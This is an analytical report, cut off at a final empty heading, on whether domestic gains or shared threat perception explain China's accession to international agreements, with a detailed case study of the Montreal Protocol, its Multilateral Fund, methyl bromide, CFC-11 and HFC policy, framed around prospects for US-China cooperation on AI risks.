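# Do domestic gains explain when China joins international agreements on shared threats?

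## What the explanation claims and how to test it

China has joined many international agreements on dangers that cross borders. In 1991 it acceded to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. It ratified the United Nations climate convention in 1993 and the Paris Agreement in 2016, and the World Health Organization's rules on epidemics have bound it since 2007. One explanation is that China joined for domestic gains. On this view, the agreements brought China cleaner air, new industries, better public health, foreign money and access to markets, and a shared sense of danger had little to do with its decisions to join.

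Writers on artificial intelligence ask this question because they want to know whether China would help contain the dangers of a technology in which it competes with the United States. Some treat the older agreements as an encouraging precedent. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation as threats that states have tackled despite opposed world views. Greminger argues that a "shared perception of threat may be sufficient" to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly groups climate change, pandemics and emerging technologies as problems on which the two powers have to cooperate. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the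 Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher cites the Montreal Protocol as a partial precedent for a treaty against AI that far exceeds human abilities, but warns that such a treaty would be far from routine.

Other advocates instead cite American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear dangers during the Cold War, including Brundage and Werner (2025) in *America First Meets Safety First* and Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. Domestic gains are much less able to explain this precedent, because a nuclear hotline did not give either superpower cleaner air or a new export industry.

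Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies draw the opposite lesson from climate and health. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), they argue that China made repeated climate pledges while building coal plants at a record rate, and that it withheld critical information in the earliest stages of the COVID-19 outbreak. They expect China to use cooperation on AI to its own advantage in the same way, trading promises of safety for American technology. But much of their evidence concerns what China did after joining, which leaves open why it joined.

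The role of self-interest is common ground. Greminger, too, writes that states cooperate when they see an interest in it. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) bases its proposal on this point. It argues that each government should reduce AI risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and that the official dialogue the two countries agreed on in 2026 should help each of them do it better. The disagreement is over which interest led China to join the earlier agreements. If fear of the danger was enough, then convincing Chinese leaders that AI is dangerous could be most of what is needed to gain their cooperation. If China joined because of gains at home, a safety measure that costs money and returns nothing inside China would need some other source of support.

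### Joining, complying and leading

A *threat regime* is a treaty or standing set of international rules meant to reduce a danger that crosses borders. One example is the ozone regime, which rests on the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, thin the ozone layer, which filters out ultraviolet light. The regime sets dates by which countries must stop making and using these chemicals. Developing countries got later dates and, from 1990, a Multilateral Fund to pay their costs of complying.

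The climate regime began in 1992 with a framework convention that set a common aim but no binding national limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions only for industrialised countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every member sets its own target.

For disease, the main agreement is the International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization's members revised in 2005. They require governments to watch for outbreaks and to report those that might spread abroad. The regulations bind every member that does not object within a set period, so China became bound by them without ratifying them.

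*Joining* means signing or ratifying an agreement (or, for the health rules, letting the deadline for objections pass). *Complying* means doing what the agreement requires, and *leading* means pressing other countries to accept stricter rules or going beyond the rules to encourage others to follow. A motive that explains one of these may not explain another. China ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and published a national climate programme in 2007, yet according to *Exploring China's Position on International Climate Change Policy* (2011) it had still refused every commitment to cut emissions. China argued that its emissions per head were low, that it bore little historical responsibility, and that it lacked money and technology. Ratifying Kyoto therefore required little of China, so it is poor evidence for any strong motive.

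### What counts as a gain

A *domestic gain* is any benefit inside China from joining an agreement or complying with it, apart from China's share of the reduction in global danger. For example, less flooding in Shanghai because seas rise more slowly is not a domestic gain, since preventing such harm is the purpose of climate treaties. Counting it would make the explanation true by definition.

A *co-benefit* is a domestic gain that China gets from the protective action itself, even if no other country acts. Cleaner air from burning less coal is an example, since people in Hebei breathe it whether or not India also cuts its coal use. A foreign grant towards a new boiler is not a co-benefit, even if the boiler also cleans the air, because the money comes from a donor who can stop paying.

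That grant is a *side payment*, meaning money, technology or a concession that others give a country in return for joining or complying with an agreement. A Chinese solar panel maker's profits are not a side payment, because foreign buyers pay for the panels regardless of what China has ratified. If Washington loosened its export controls on AI chips in return for Chinese promises on safety, the loosening would be a side payment. Sheehan argues against that bargain because promises made as a half-hearted concession to a foreign government would not make AI systems safe.

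A *trade penalty* is a loss of market access that a country suffers for staying outside an agreement. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. The current American chip controls are not a trade penalty, because there is no agreement China could join to escape them. Vandenbergh (2008), in *Climate Change*, proposed using China's exports to influence its climate incentives. Such pressure is a trade penalty only if China loses sales because it stays outside an agreement.

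*Reputation* is how other governments and foreign publics see China. *Understanding China's Climate Change Policy* lists a better international image among China's foreign policy aims, along with sovereignty and solidarity with developing countries. China would be acting for reputation if it joined a climate agreement to avoid blame from African states, but not if it joined to calm its own citizens' anger about smog. In real cases, the motives can be hard to tell apart. Christina Knight and Scott Singer, in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), describe the case of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The government first praised the work, but after scientists abroad objected, it punished He and outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind. The obvious explanation is that the government wanted to protect China's scientific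 reputation, but officials may also have come to think the experiments were dangerous.

*Threat recognition* is a belief among leaders that the danger would seriously harm China, held strongly enough to change policy. Leaders would meet this definition if they revised their estimate of what rising seas would do to the coast and tightened coal policy for that reason. Signing a declaration of concern is not enough. Siddiqui and colleagues note that China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges possible catastrophic harm from AI, but signing it did not oblige anyone to change anything.

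Preventing political unrest, which comes up constantly in writing on China, can be either a domestic co-benefit or a response to the shared threat. Wiener (2008), in *Climate Change Policy and Policy Change in China*, describes leaders who feared that environmental damage could lead to demands for political change, at a time when the government was reporting about 1,000 environmental protests a week. Where people are protesting about dirty air, less unrest is a co-benefit of burning less coal. But Wiener also means unrest over droughts, floods and the loss of farmland caused by climate change. That unrest is part of the global danger, so a leadership that cuts emissions to prevent it has recognised the threat, even if its first concern is staying in power.

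The explanation has a narrow and a broad version. In the *narrow version*, co-benefits alone determined China's decision. In the *broad version*, domestic gains of all kinds determined it, including side payments and avoided trade penalties. Neither version includes reputation, because reputation is what people outside China think. If the broad version included reputation too, hardly any decision could contradict it.

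### The decision rule

Wiener states the premise behind most of this literature: countries join treaties where joining brings a net national benefit over not joining. Written out with the terms above, China joins if

H + B + S + T + R > C

where H is China's own share of the harm avoided, B the co-benefits, S the side payments, T the trade penalties it escapes, R the reputation it gains and C the cost. Each letter stands for a difference between two situations, one in which China joins and complies and one in which it does neither, and each takes the value that China's leaders believe it has, since they make the decision.

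Only H depends on what other countries do about the danger. A tonne of carbon dioxide from Hebei mixes into the same atmosphere as a tonne from Ohio, so the harm China escapes depends on everybody's emissions. Side payments and penalties also come from abroad, but they depend on how other countries treat China. A donor could keep paying for Chinese factories while its own emissions rose. H also tends to be small because of the free-rider problem. China benefits from the cuts other countries would make anyway, whether or not it joins, so H includes only the protection added by China's own effort and by any extra effort its joining draws from others.

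The size of H can be disputed. Sunstein (2008), in *The World vs. the United States and China?*, argued that the two largest emitters would probably bear a disproportionate share of the cost of deep cuts and that, on prominent projections, they would not suffer the most from warming. On those figures the sum might well be negative for China, and Sunstein suggested an appeal to moral obligation. Wiener replied that the figures were out of date. Newer studies, some by Chinese experts, expected drought in the north, floods in the south and rising seas along the coast (a larger H). Wiener added that cutting emissions would also reduce deadly air pollution (B), a treaty could give China spare emission allowances to sell (S), leadership might suit a rising power (R), and new technology was lowering C. Because this case for optimism relies on almost every term at once, it cannot show which one would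 decide whether China joins.

Three invented cases show why that is a problem. In each, the cost is 10 and, for simplicity, every other term except harm avoided and co-benefit is zero.

| Harm avoided | Co-benefit | Both together | Without the co-benefit | Without the harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12: joins | 4: stays out | 8: stays out |
| 4 | 11 | 15: joins | 4: stays out | 11: joins |
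| 11 | 4 | 15: joins | 11: joins | 4: stays out |

If reducing the threat is worth 4 to China and the co-benefit of cleaner air is worth 8, neither alone covers the cost, and China joins only because it has both motives. If the values are 4 and 11, the cleaner air is enough and the threat doesn't affect the outcome. If they are 11 and 4, reducing the threat is enough and China would join without the cleaner air.

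If historians proved that China would have refused without the cleaner air, they would show that domestic gains were necessary, but not that the threat did not matter. China would refuse without the cleaner air if reducing the threat is worth 4 and the co-benefit is worth 8, and also if they are worth 4 and 11. With 4 and 8, China would also refuse without the threat, even though the co-benefit is twice as large. To show that the threat did not matter, historians would need different evidence that China would have joined without it.

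In letters, "domestic gains were necessary" means that H + R was less than C. In the narrow version, B alone exceeded C, and in the broad version, B + S + T did. If China refused before a payment arrived and accepted afterward, that supports the claim of necessity. It cannot establish either version, because H was in the sum on both dates.

When co-benefits alone exceed the cost, a government has reason to clean up its coal with or without a treaty. China then gives up almost nothing by joining, because it promises only what it would do anyway, and the treaty itself adds little. More generally, Finus and Rübbelke argue in *Public good provision and ancillary benefits* that such benefits, if governments notice them, raise the level of protection whether or not countries cooperate. If the narrow version holds for some agreement, Chinese action should often start before the agreement or outside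 it.

The rule treats China as a single decision-maker that weighs its total gains against its total losses. In practice, one ministry or province may gain while another loses, and the political scientists Jessica Chen Weiss and Jeremy Wallace base their theory of Chinese foreign policy partly on such divisions. It is also impossible to look up the size of these gains and losses in a government's files. The rule has a more limited use in distinguishing claims that sound alike.

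### Vulnerability and the cost of action

The best-known theory of this type comes from Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*. They tried to explain why some governments press for strict environmental rules while others resist them. They used two variables, a country's vulnerability to the environmental damage and the cost of reducing the pollution as a share of national income. Countries fall into four roles depending on whether each variable is high or low. The basic scheme does not include co-benefits.

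| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Bystander | Pusher |
| High cost | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers demand strict rules because they have much to lose from the damage and can act at low cost. Draggers are in the opposite position and resist such rules. Bystanders could act at low cost but have little to lose from the damage, while intermediates have much to lose but face high costs.

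The theory has had mixed success. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report in *National Self-interest* (2002) that its predictions largely held for the ozone negotiations. For acid rain in Europe, it explained the pushers well, but the other three groups mostly did little. They also describe a test on climate policy by Ian Rowlands, who rated 24 countries, allowed for secondary benefits, and sorted them into pushers, intermediates and draggers. Eleven countries behaved as predicted, a modest improvement on the eight or so that random guessing among three roles would have got right. Yasuko Kawashima's interviews on five industrialised countries found motives that the two variables miss, such as Japan's wish for an active international role, which this report calls reputation.

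Co-benefits enter the explanation by lowering the net cost of abatement. The 1994 article defines abatement costs as the resources a policy consumes, without subtracting any benefits it brings. If a policy costs 10 and brings cleaner air worth 8, subtracting the co-benefit leaves a net cost of 2. The country then moves from the high-cost row to the low-cost row, so a dragger becomes a bystander and an intermediate becomes a pusher. Side payments work the same way, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta recommend them as a way to change what governments want.

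Some critics told Sprinz and Vaahtoranta to drop vulnerability from their explanation and keep only costs. They refused because costs alone could not explain why a country would accept costly remedies. A defender of the costs-only version can reply that the remedies were not costly once co-benefits are counted. If so, China should look like a bystander with a net cost below zero, willing to act and to sign but with no particular wish for strict rules on other countries. If China feared the danger, it should behave like an intermediate or a pusher and care a great deal about what other countries do.

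A later extension of the theory covers compliance as well as negotiation. It suggests that a dragger signs to extract resources from other countries or to influence the next round of talks, and such a country is expected to comply little or not at all. A pusher should comply fully or do more than the rules require if it signs, and should do much of what the agreement demands even if it doesn't. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a country is a pusher or a dragger.

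### Four tests

**Does joining follow a change in gains or a change in beliefs?** If China refuses for years, then joins once money becomes available while its view of the danger stays the same, the money was necessary. If the money was always available and China joined only after new science changed its view, the change in belief was necessary. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta give a clear example from Europe. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly it had damaged their own forests. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also predicted that China would favour emission cuts much more strongly if it changed its view of the danger that rising seas pose to its low-lying coast.

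Timing shows only which term tipped the decision. In the earlier case of 4 and 8, if the co-benefit rose from 3 to 8 while the harm avoided stayed at 4, the total went from 7 to 12 and China joined after a change in gains. If the harm avoided rose from 1 to 4 while the co-benefit stayed at 8, the total went from 9 to 12 and China joined after a change in beliefs. The final motives are the same in both histories. A fall in cost could also tip the decision, as cheaper substitutes did for some countries in the ozone talks. Sometimes the terms change at about the same time. The Chinese studies Wiener cites, which raised the expected damage from warming, appeared in 2006 and 2007, and a 2007 joint report by the World Bank and China's environment agency put the cost of pollution at nearly 6 percent of national income.

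**Does China accept only the obligations that benefit it?** Both versions of the explanation predict that China will accept duties whose benefits outweigh their burdens and refuse the rest. Its position under the Kyoto Protocol fits this prediction. China belonged to the protocol, took no limit on its emissions, and could sell credits from clean projects to richer countries. According to Wiener's summary of his analysis, ZhongXiang Zhang gave this as one reason for China's reluctance to accept a cap, since the credits sold for nearly as much as formal allowances would have under a cap.

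A refusal is weak evidence, though, because a government that fears the threat may also refuse. It may hope that other countries will act instead, or think it unfair for a poorer country to pay for a problem that richer ones caused. An acceptance would be more informative if the obligation's burdens outweighed its domestic benefits, and China received no payment for accepting and faced no penalty for refusing. One clear case would count heavily against the broad version of the explanation and leave reputation and threat recognition as the remaining possibilities.

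**Does China continue when partners leave?** When a large country leaves an agreement, the harm avoided (H) usually shrinks, while the co-benefits stay the same. Suppose a departure cuts H by more than half. If H is 4 and the co-benefits are 11, a fall in H to 1 leaves a total of 12, still above the cost, so China should continue. If H is 11 and the co-benefits are 4, a fall in H to 5 leaves a total of 9, below the cost, so China should stop. This can be tested because the United States has withdrawn from climate accords and from the World Health Organization, as Chatham House notes. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reported that, during a visit by the American climate envoy John Kerry, Xi Jinping told a conference in China that the country would decarbonise on its own timeline and that others would not drive it. Any government might say that out of pride, so spending and emissions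 are better evidence than speeches. Membership is also poor evidence, at least where each member writes its own target and staying in requires little.

Persistence also has more than one possible cause. A rival's exit leaves room for leadership, so R may rise as H falls. Some dangers also give a country reason to protect itself even if others do nothing. In 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden both affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. This restraint brought no co-benefit like cleaner air, but each side had its own reasons not to let a machine control its nuclear weapons, which could include fear of an accident. The best cases for testing co-benefits are therefore those in which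 China's effort does little to reduce the danger unless others join in.

**Does action stop when payment stops?** This test separates the broad version of the explanation from the narrow one. If China joined for the co-benefits, its factories should keep complying after the last grant. If it joined for side payments, compliance should fade when the payments end, as one would also expect of the dragger that signs in order to extract resources. How much the test shows depends on the kind of cost. Destroying a waste gas costs money every month, and a plant can turn off the equipment once it is no longer paid, so a plant that stops at that point is good evidence that the payments were the reason it acted. Converting a refrigerator factory to a new coolant is mostly a single expense, and the factory would have to pay again to switch back, so a factory that keeps using the new coolant fits either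 version.

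## Ozone: payments, market access and ministry interests

China stayed outside the Montreal Protocol for almost four years. It joined in June 1991, a year after the members agreed to pay developing countries' costs of complying. *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003) gives the fullest account of that decision. Jimin Zhao interviewed officials from the environment agency, the State Planning Commission and industrial ministries, mostly in 1997. The study concludes that the Multilateral Fund, which covers these costs, was the main reason China joined and complied. This conclusion calls for caution, partly because the officials were recalling events from six to ten years earlier and many of them worked for the agency that handled the Fund's money.

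### From the first research to ratification

Chinese scientists were studying ozone loss before anyone offered China money. In 1984 Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, began to study its potential effects and how much China might add to it. The work attracted national attention and prompted Song Jian, the head of the State Science and Technology Commission, to send observers to a United Nations working group in Rome in May 1986. This was the first time China took part in negotiating the Protocol.

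In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, told the National Environmental Protection Agency to coordinate a review of the costs and benefits of signing the Protocol. The ministries were mostly worried about trade. Article 4 bars members from trading with non-members in the controlled chemicals, in goods that contain them and in goods made with them. If China stayed out, it could lose foreign buyers for the refrigerators its factories wanted to export, as well as the foreign CFCs its industry depended on. Those CFCs still made up 40 percent of national consumption in 1991.

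The 1987 Protocol had no specific provision for financial help. Some officials in the review thought China had an international duty to cut production and could sign first, then lead other developing countries in asking for aid. The ministries instead agreed that China would not sign until the Protocol guaranteed money and technology. At the members' first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, Chinese delegates proposed an international fund, and India worked with them. Both governments argued that rich countries had done most of the damage and that poor countries had to deal with poverty and disease first. China had bargaining power because it was the developing world's largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals, and its output could grow fast.

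The members created the Fund in London in June 1990. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Status of ratification* (2003) shows that China joined the Vienna Convention in September 1989, during the dispute over money, and both the Protocol and the London Amendment on 14 June 1991. The convention sets no date for giving up any chemical. China accepted it without payment because it cost almost nothing, but held out on the Protocol because it might close factories.

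The timing is good evidence that the money was necessary. But a government willing to join without payment would have every reason to hide this while donors were deciding whether to pay. Some developing countries (Mexico, Egypt, Kenya, Malaysia and Brazil) joined before the London meeting without waiting for the Fund. China might eventually have followed them, especially as each new member widened the trade ban. The scientific evidence also grew stronger in these years, as researchers tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, but Zhao and Ortolano do not report that this changed any ministry's position. The best sign that China was doing more than bargaining is the opposition inside its own government.

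### Which ministries gained and which lost

The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that foreign suppliers would provide the substitutes and that Chinese plants, most of them new, would have to close. The State Planning Commission opposed joining at first because it thought China lacked the money and technology to replace the chemicals and that growth would suffer.

The Ministry of Light Industry, by contrast, favored ratification. It supervised the refrigerator makers, who could not sell refrigerators made with CFCs to member countries unless China ratified. It told the Planning Commission that giving up CFCs would do little economic harm as long as substitutes were available. A fund that paid for substitutes met both the Planning Commission's main objection and Light Industry's condition that substitutes be available. The chemical producers had less to gain, although the Fund later paid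 some of them to close production lines.

The Planning Commission and the Ministry of Chemical Industry had both resisted the treaty, but once there was money to manage, they wanted to run its implementation. So did Light Industry. They argued that the environment agency had little experience of managing projects or working with international organisations, but the State Council chose it anyway.

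The agency gained a lot from the role. Its Project Management Office, set up in 1992, obtained equipment, training, travel abroad and the power to allocate grants. By 1999 the office had more than 40 employees, half of them temporary, while the whole agency had about 200. The agency became a full ministry-level body in 1998 and took over powers from the Foreign Ministry to negotiate environmental treaties. Most of these gains came after ratification, so they better explain why China complied than why it joined. They also went to officials and did not necessarily benefit the country.

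Sometimes the two conflicted. Until 1997 the agency kept local environmental bureaus out of the ozone work, even though those bureaus normally enforced its regulations. The agency said this simplified management, but some bureaus believed it wanted to keep control of the Fund's money. Industrial ministries had reason to overstate how much of the chemicals their factories used, because a higher figure could bring a larger grant.

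### How the Fund pays

The Multilateral Fund covers *incremental cost*, the extra amount a country spends by phasing out a chemical instead of continuing to use it for the same service. Industrialised countries finance the fund. They refill it every three years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on environmental talks. An executive committee approves the grants, and the World Bank and three other agencies carry out the work. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts the total so far at $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries.

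To qualify, a government has to submit a national programme, set up an office to run it and report its data every year. China did all this quickly. The State Council approved the programme in January 1993, and the Fund's committee accepted it two months later. But in 1996 China's production of the chemicals was 94 percent above the programme's voluntary target, and its consumption was 65 percent above.

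One cause was the method of payment. At first each factory applied for a grant to pay for its own conversion, which did not stop its competitors from expanding. Chinese rules were too weak to stop them either, since most were circulars that carried no penalties and exempted existing firms. In the foam industry, more than 1,000 small manufacturers received no money, and many had not heard of the Fund or of any duty to cut CFCs. The sector's CFC consumption rose from 1991 to 1997.

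In 1995 the Fund's secretariat introduced payment by sector, which China first used in 1998 for halons, the chemicals in some fire extinguishers. The committee agrees to pay the incremental cost of a plan for a whole industry, but releases each year's money only if the industry as a whole has met its target. This gives the government a reason to watch every producer. China issued production quotas, cut them each year and let firms sell them.

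China also used auctions to cut halon production. Each participating producer named a price, in yuan per kilogram of ozone-depleting potential, for closing all or part of its production. The environment agency accepted the lowest offers until the year's money ran out. A firm that asked for much more than its real costs risked losing to a lower bidder, so each grant bought larger cuts.

In *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* (2002), Zhao found payment by sector far more effective than payment by project because it closed major loopholes. By 1999, halon production and consumption were both about 44 percent below their 1995–97 averages. CFC consumption was about 17 percent below the Protocol's limit, and CFC production was only slightly below it. China thus met the CFC freeze on time and the halon freeze before its 2002 deadline.

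The limits were set at China's average levels for 1995–97, so its overshoot in those years made them easier to meet. It is also hard to separate the effect of payment by sector from that of other reforms, because the environment agency gave local bureaus a role in 1997 and the quotas began soon afterwards. Zhao (2005), in *Implementing international environmental treaties in developing countries*, credits these other reforms too, but still gives the Fund a key role.

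China has received a large share of the money. It had received $420 million by July 1999, according to the India Environment Portal's *China receives $420 mln to protect ozone layer* (1999), which cites the news agency Xinhua. Grist reported that China said it needed $860 million to finish the job. In 2011 the Fund agreed to another $265 million to reduce the use of HCFCs, a group of weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that had replaced CFCs (IISD, 2011). UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* describes a further programme, worth up to $385 million, to end HCFC production.

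Together these sums come to about $1.07 billion, nearly a quarter of everything the Fund has granted. They exclude anything the Fund approved for China between mid-1999 and mid-2011, so the full total is probably higher. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes China as the largest recipient. *China makes significant contribution to ozone layer recovery* (Xinhua, 2025) reports that China has eliminated about 628,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, more than half of the developing countries' total.

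Chinese officials followed the funding closely. In 1996 the government said that it would meet its obligations provided that "sufficient funds are made available" and that it received the technology. The Fund's shortfall of almost $10 million in December 1994 had added to fears in Beijing that rich countries would lose interest. Partly for that reason, officials wanted to phase out the chemicals well before the deadlines, while funding was still available. But in the same year China offered to wait for some of its own grants so that other countries could receive theirs, which suggests that money was not its only motive.

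Market access continued to matter after ratification. Refrigerator makers asked for an environmental label that would satisfy European requirements, and the government created one in 1993. By July 1998, 27 of China's refrigerator manufacturers, out of fewer than 40, had the label for models with little or no CFC. Only a few of them exported, and many of the others switched to these models because they expected the label to help sales in China.

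### Methyl bromide

China did not treat every part of the ozone regime alike. UNEP's list and later records give these dates.

| Agreement | What it added | Agreed | China joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | A framework without required cuts | 1985 | 1989 |
| Montreal Protocol | Cuts in CFCs and halons | 1987 | 1991 |
| London Amendment | The Multilateral Fund and further requirements | 1990 | 1991 |
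| Copenhagen Amendment | Controls on methyl bromide and HCFCs | 1992 | 2003 |
| Kigali Amendment | Controls on HFCs | 2016 | 2021 |

Methyl bromide, a toxic gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, was the main reason China waited eleven years to ratify the Copenhagen Amendment. Later decisions required developing countries to freeze their use of the gas at the 1995–98 average by 2002, cut it by 20 percent by 2005 and end it by 2015, with some exemptions. The environment agency pressed for ratification, but the Ministry of Agriculture and the State Tobacco Monopoly opposed it because they feared for vegetable and tobacco growing. In November 1999 China spent about $2.2 million to host the Protocol's annual meeting, which adopted the Beijing Amendment. China had still not ratified that amendment four years later.

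Money was available for methyl bromide too, but countries could get little of it until they ratified. According to Zhao and Ortolano, Chinese officials wanted aid to test the alternatives in Chinese soils before deciding whether to ratify. The promise of later help was not enough to persuade the government while it didn't know how high the cost would be.

Meanwhile, China's production of methyl bromide grew. Pesticide Action Network's *Global Coalition Urges China to Control Sales of Methyl Bromide* (2001) reported that China made 2,320 tonnes in 1998, by far the most in the developing world, and cited a forecast that consumption would rise from under 500 tonnes in 1995 to over 4,000 in 2002. A Chinese company was marketing the gas worldwide.

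China joined the Copenhagen Amendment on 22 April 2003. By then at least three things had changed. First, foreign markets were closing. In 1997 the Protocol's members had agreed to ban trade in methyl bromide with countries outside the Copenhagen Amendment. The ban applied only to countries that ratified the 1997 changes, but 107 had done so by November 2003. A notice in the Federal Register (2003), the American government's official journal, describes such bans as part of an agreed strategy "to encourage ratification of each successive amendment package". The American ban took effect after China had joined, so it cannot have caused China to join, but exporters could anticipate it. According to China Daily's *China to ban ozone-harming chemical* (2003), China's three producers could make 8,400 tonnes a year but had made little more than 3,500 in 2002. This spare capacity gave them a reason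 to want buyers abroad.

The freeze had also become easy to meet. *National phase out of Methyl Bromide*, a proposal to the Fund by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), reports that China's consumption in 2002 was slightly below the baseline. The rise to 4,000 tonnes had not happened, and joining did not put China in breach of the rules.

Finally, tobacco growers could avoid fumigating soil by raising seedlings in trays floating on water. The equipment in the UNIDO proposal was estimated to cost about $49 million, and running costs were expected to fall by $27 million. Tobacco accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the proposal's equipment costs. The two opponents of ratification, the tobacco monopoly and the Ministry of Agriculture, were to help run the programme, with the monopoly in charge of the work on tobacco.

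The order of events cannot show which of these changes was decisive. But they all reduced the drawbacks of joining or increased the drawbacks of staying out, and none required Chinese leaders to change their views on the ozone layer.

### Did action outlast payment?

China was due to end its production and use of CFCs by 2010, and it reported that it had. In 2018 American and European scientists found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had fallen only half as fast since 2013 as in the decade before. They estimated extra emissions of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, bought and tested chemicals in China and found manufacturers using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In a 2019 paper, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used atmospheric measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Yang puts China's share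 at more than half.

According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, whose explanation Yang retells, some foam makers secretly returned to CFC-11 because the HCFC that had replaced it became more expensive. Around 2012 China had tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings, and in 2013 it had begun to phase out the HCFC as well. CFC-11 came already blended into the liquid the firms bought, so switching back probably required little new equipment. The Fund and the environment agency had failed to reach this industry of small, scattered firms in the 1990s.

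At a meeting of the Protocol's members in July 2018, the Chinese delegation denounced the campaigners' report as baseless, but its government still investigated. Between August and October, inspectors visited 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in the products of ten, and discovered two illegal production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes of the chemical. In November, China told the members that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". It ran a second national inspection campaign in 2019, introduced new detection methods and rewards for tip-offs, and raised the penalties in 2024.

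In 2021 Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported that emissions from eastern China had declined. That measurement is better evidence of success than the inspections, because inspectors found only a tiny fraction of what scientists and campaigners thought was being used.

Some foam makers dropped the safer chemical once it became expensive, so their earlier conversion had not made compliance worthwhile for them. The government enforced the ban after the Fund had stopped paying for it, which suggests that it wanted more than the original grants. But it still had money at stake, because it was receiving grants to phase out HCFCs. According to a World Bank press release (2013) on one of these grants, the Fund paid for production cuts only after verifying them. At the July 2018 meeting, Japan also warned that it might struggle to keep up its contributions if developing countries were still making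 CFC-11. A government that cared only about the Fund's money would therefore also have enforced the ban.

HFC-23 should be a better test, because destroying it costs money for as long as a plant runs. The gas is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a common refrigerant. HFC-23 does not threaten the ozone layer, but a kilogram of it warms the climate over a century as much as 14,700 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Producers first destroyed it to earn carbon credits, which they could sell to richer countries. As Yang notes, the credits were valuable enough that some producers made more of the gas just to destroy it.

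The Chinese government then paid the producers itself. The *HFC-23 and China Policy Brief* (2024), from the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, puts the subsidy at 4 yuan per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2014, or 46,800 yuan per tonne of HFC-23 at the conversion rate that officials used. It fell in steps to 1 yuan per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2019 and then stopped. From 2015 new HCFC-22 plants had to include equipment to treat HFC-23, but a general ban on releasing the gas took effect only on 15 September 2021. Older plants therefore went more than twenty months with neither the subsidy nor the general ban.

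The measurements do not show emissions staying low until 2019, jumping in 2020 and falling after the ban, as they should have if payment kept the equipment running. The studies that IGSD cites attribute 30 to 50 percent of global HFC-23 emissions to eastern China both in 2015–2019 and in 2021–2022. Northern China added about another 20 percent in the later period. Because these are shares of a global total, they are little help in tracking year-to-year changes, but they show that a lot of the gas was escaping while the subsidy was in force. The Protocol's scientific panel calculated that unreported Chinese emissions made up 18 to 55 percent of the worldwide gap between measured and reported emissions from 2015 to 2022. It is hard to test whether action outlasted payment because emissions were so incompletely controlled while the payments lasted.

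### The Kigali Amendment

HFCs are chemicals that industry adopted because they do not damage the ozone layer. Most are powerful greenhouse gases, however, and at Kigali in 2016 the Protocol's members agreed to reduce them. China had resisted this for years. Dialogue Earth's *China's shifting stance on hydrofluorocarbons* describes a dispute much like the one of the late 1980s. Chemical companies had invested heavily in HFC plants that they could not convert to other products, and they lobbied against controls. The environment ministry led the Chinese delegation but was too weak to overrule the companies. The National Development and Reform Commission, successor to the Planning Commission, had the power to do so but did not handle the ozone talks.

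By 2013, when China and the United States agreed to work together on HFCs, the United States, Japan and Europe were all discussing their own limits. Chinese air conditioner makers would have to meet those limits to export there, whatever Beijing decided. One international schedule would be easier to plan for than several national ones. The Development and Reform Commission had also made HFCs part of its domestic climate targets and was warning chemical companies to expect tighter rules.

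China ratified the Kigali Amendment in June 2021. In April 2025 five government departments issued a national plan for carrying out the Montreal Protocol, which Climate Cooperation China's *China releases 2025–2030 national plan for the implementation of the Montreal Protocol* summarises in English. The plan commits China to cutting HCFC production by 67.5 percent and use by 73.2 percent by 2025, both by 97.5 percent by 2030, and HFCs by 10 percent by 2029. The Protocol already requires China to make these cuts by these dates, apart from the slightly deeper cut in HCFC use, so the plan is better evidence of compliance than of leadership.

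The full text, the Chinese government's *中国履行《关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书》国家方案（2025—2030 年）*, also shows how important exports are. The baseline for HFC production is about twice the baseline for use. From 2029 the plan bans room air conditioners that use strongly warming refrigerants, but only those for sale within China, so manufacturers can keep supplying foreign buyers who still want them. The plan's proposed sources of finance are domestic bank lending and, possibly, government purchasing.

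### What carried the decision

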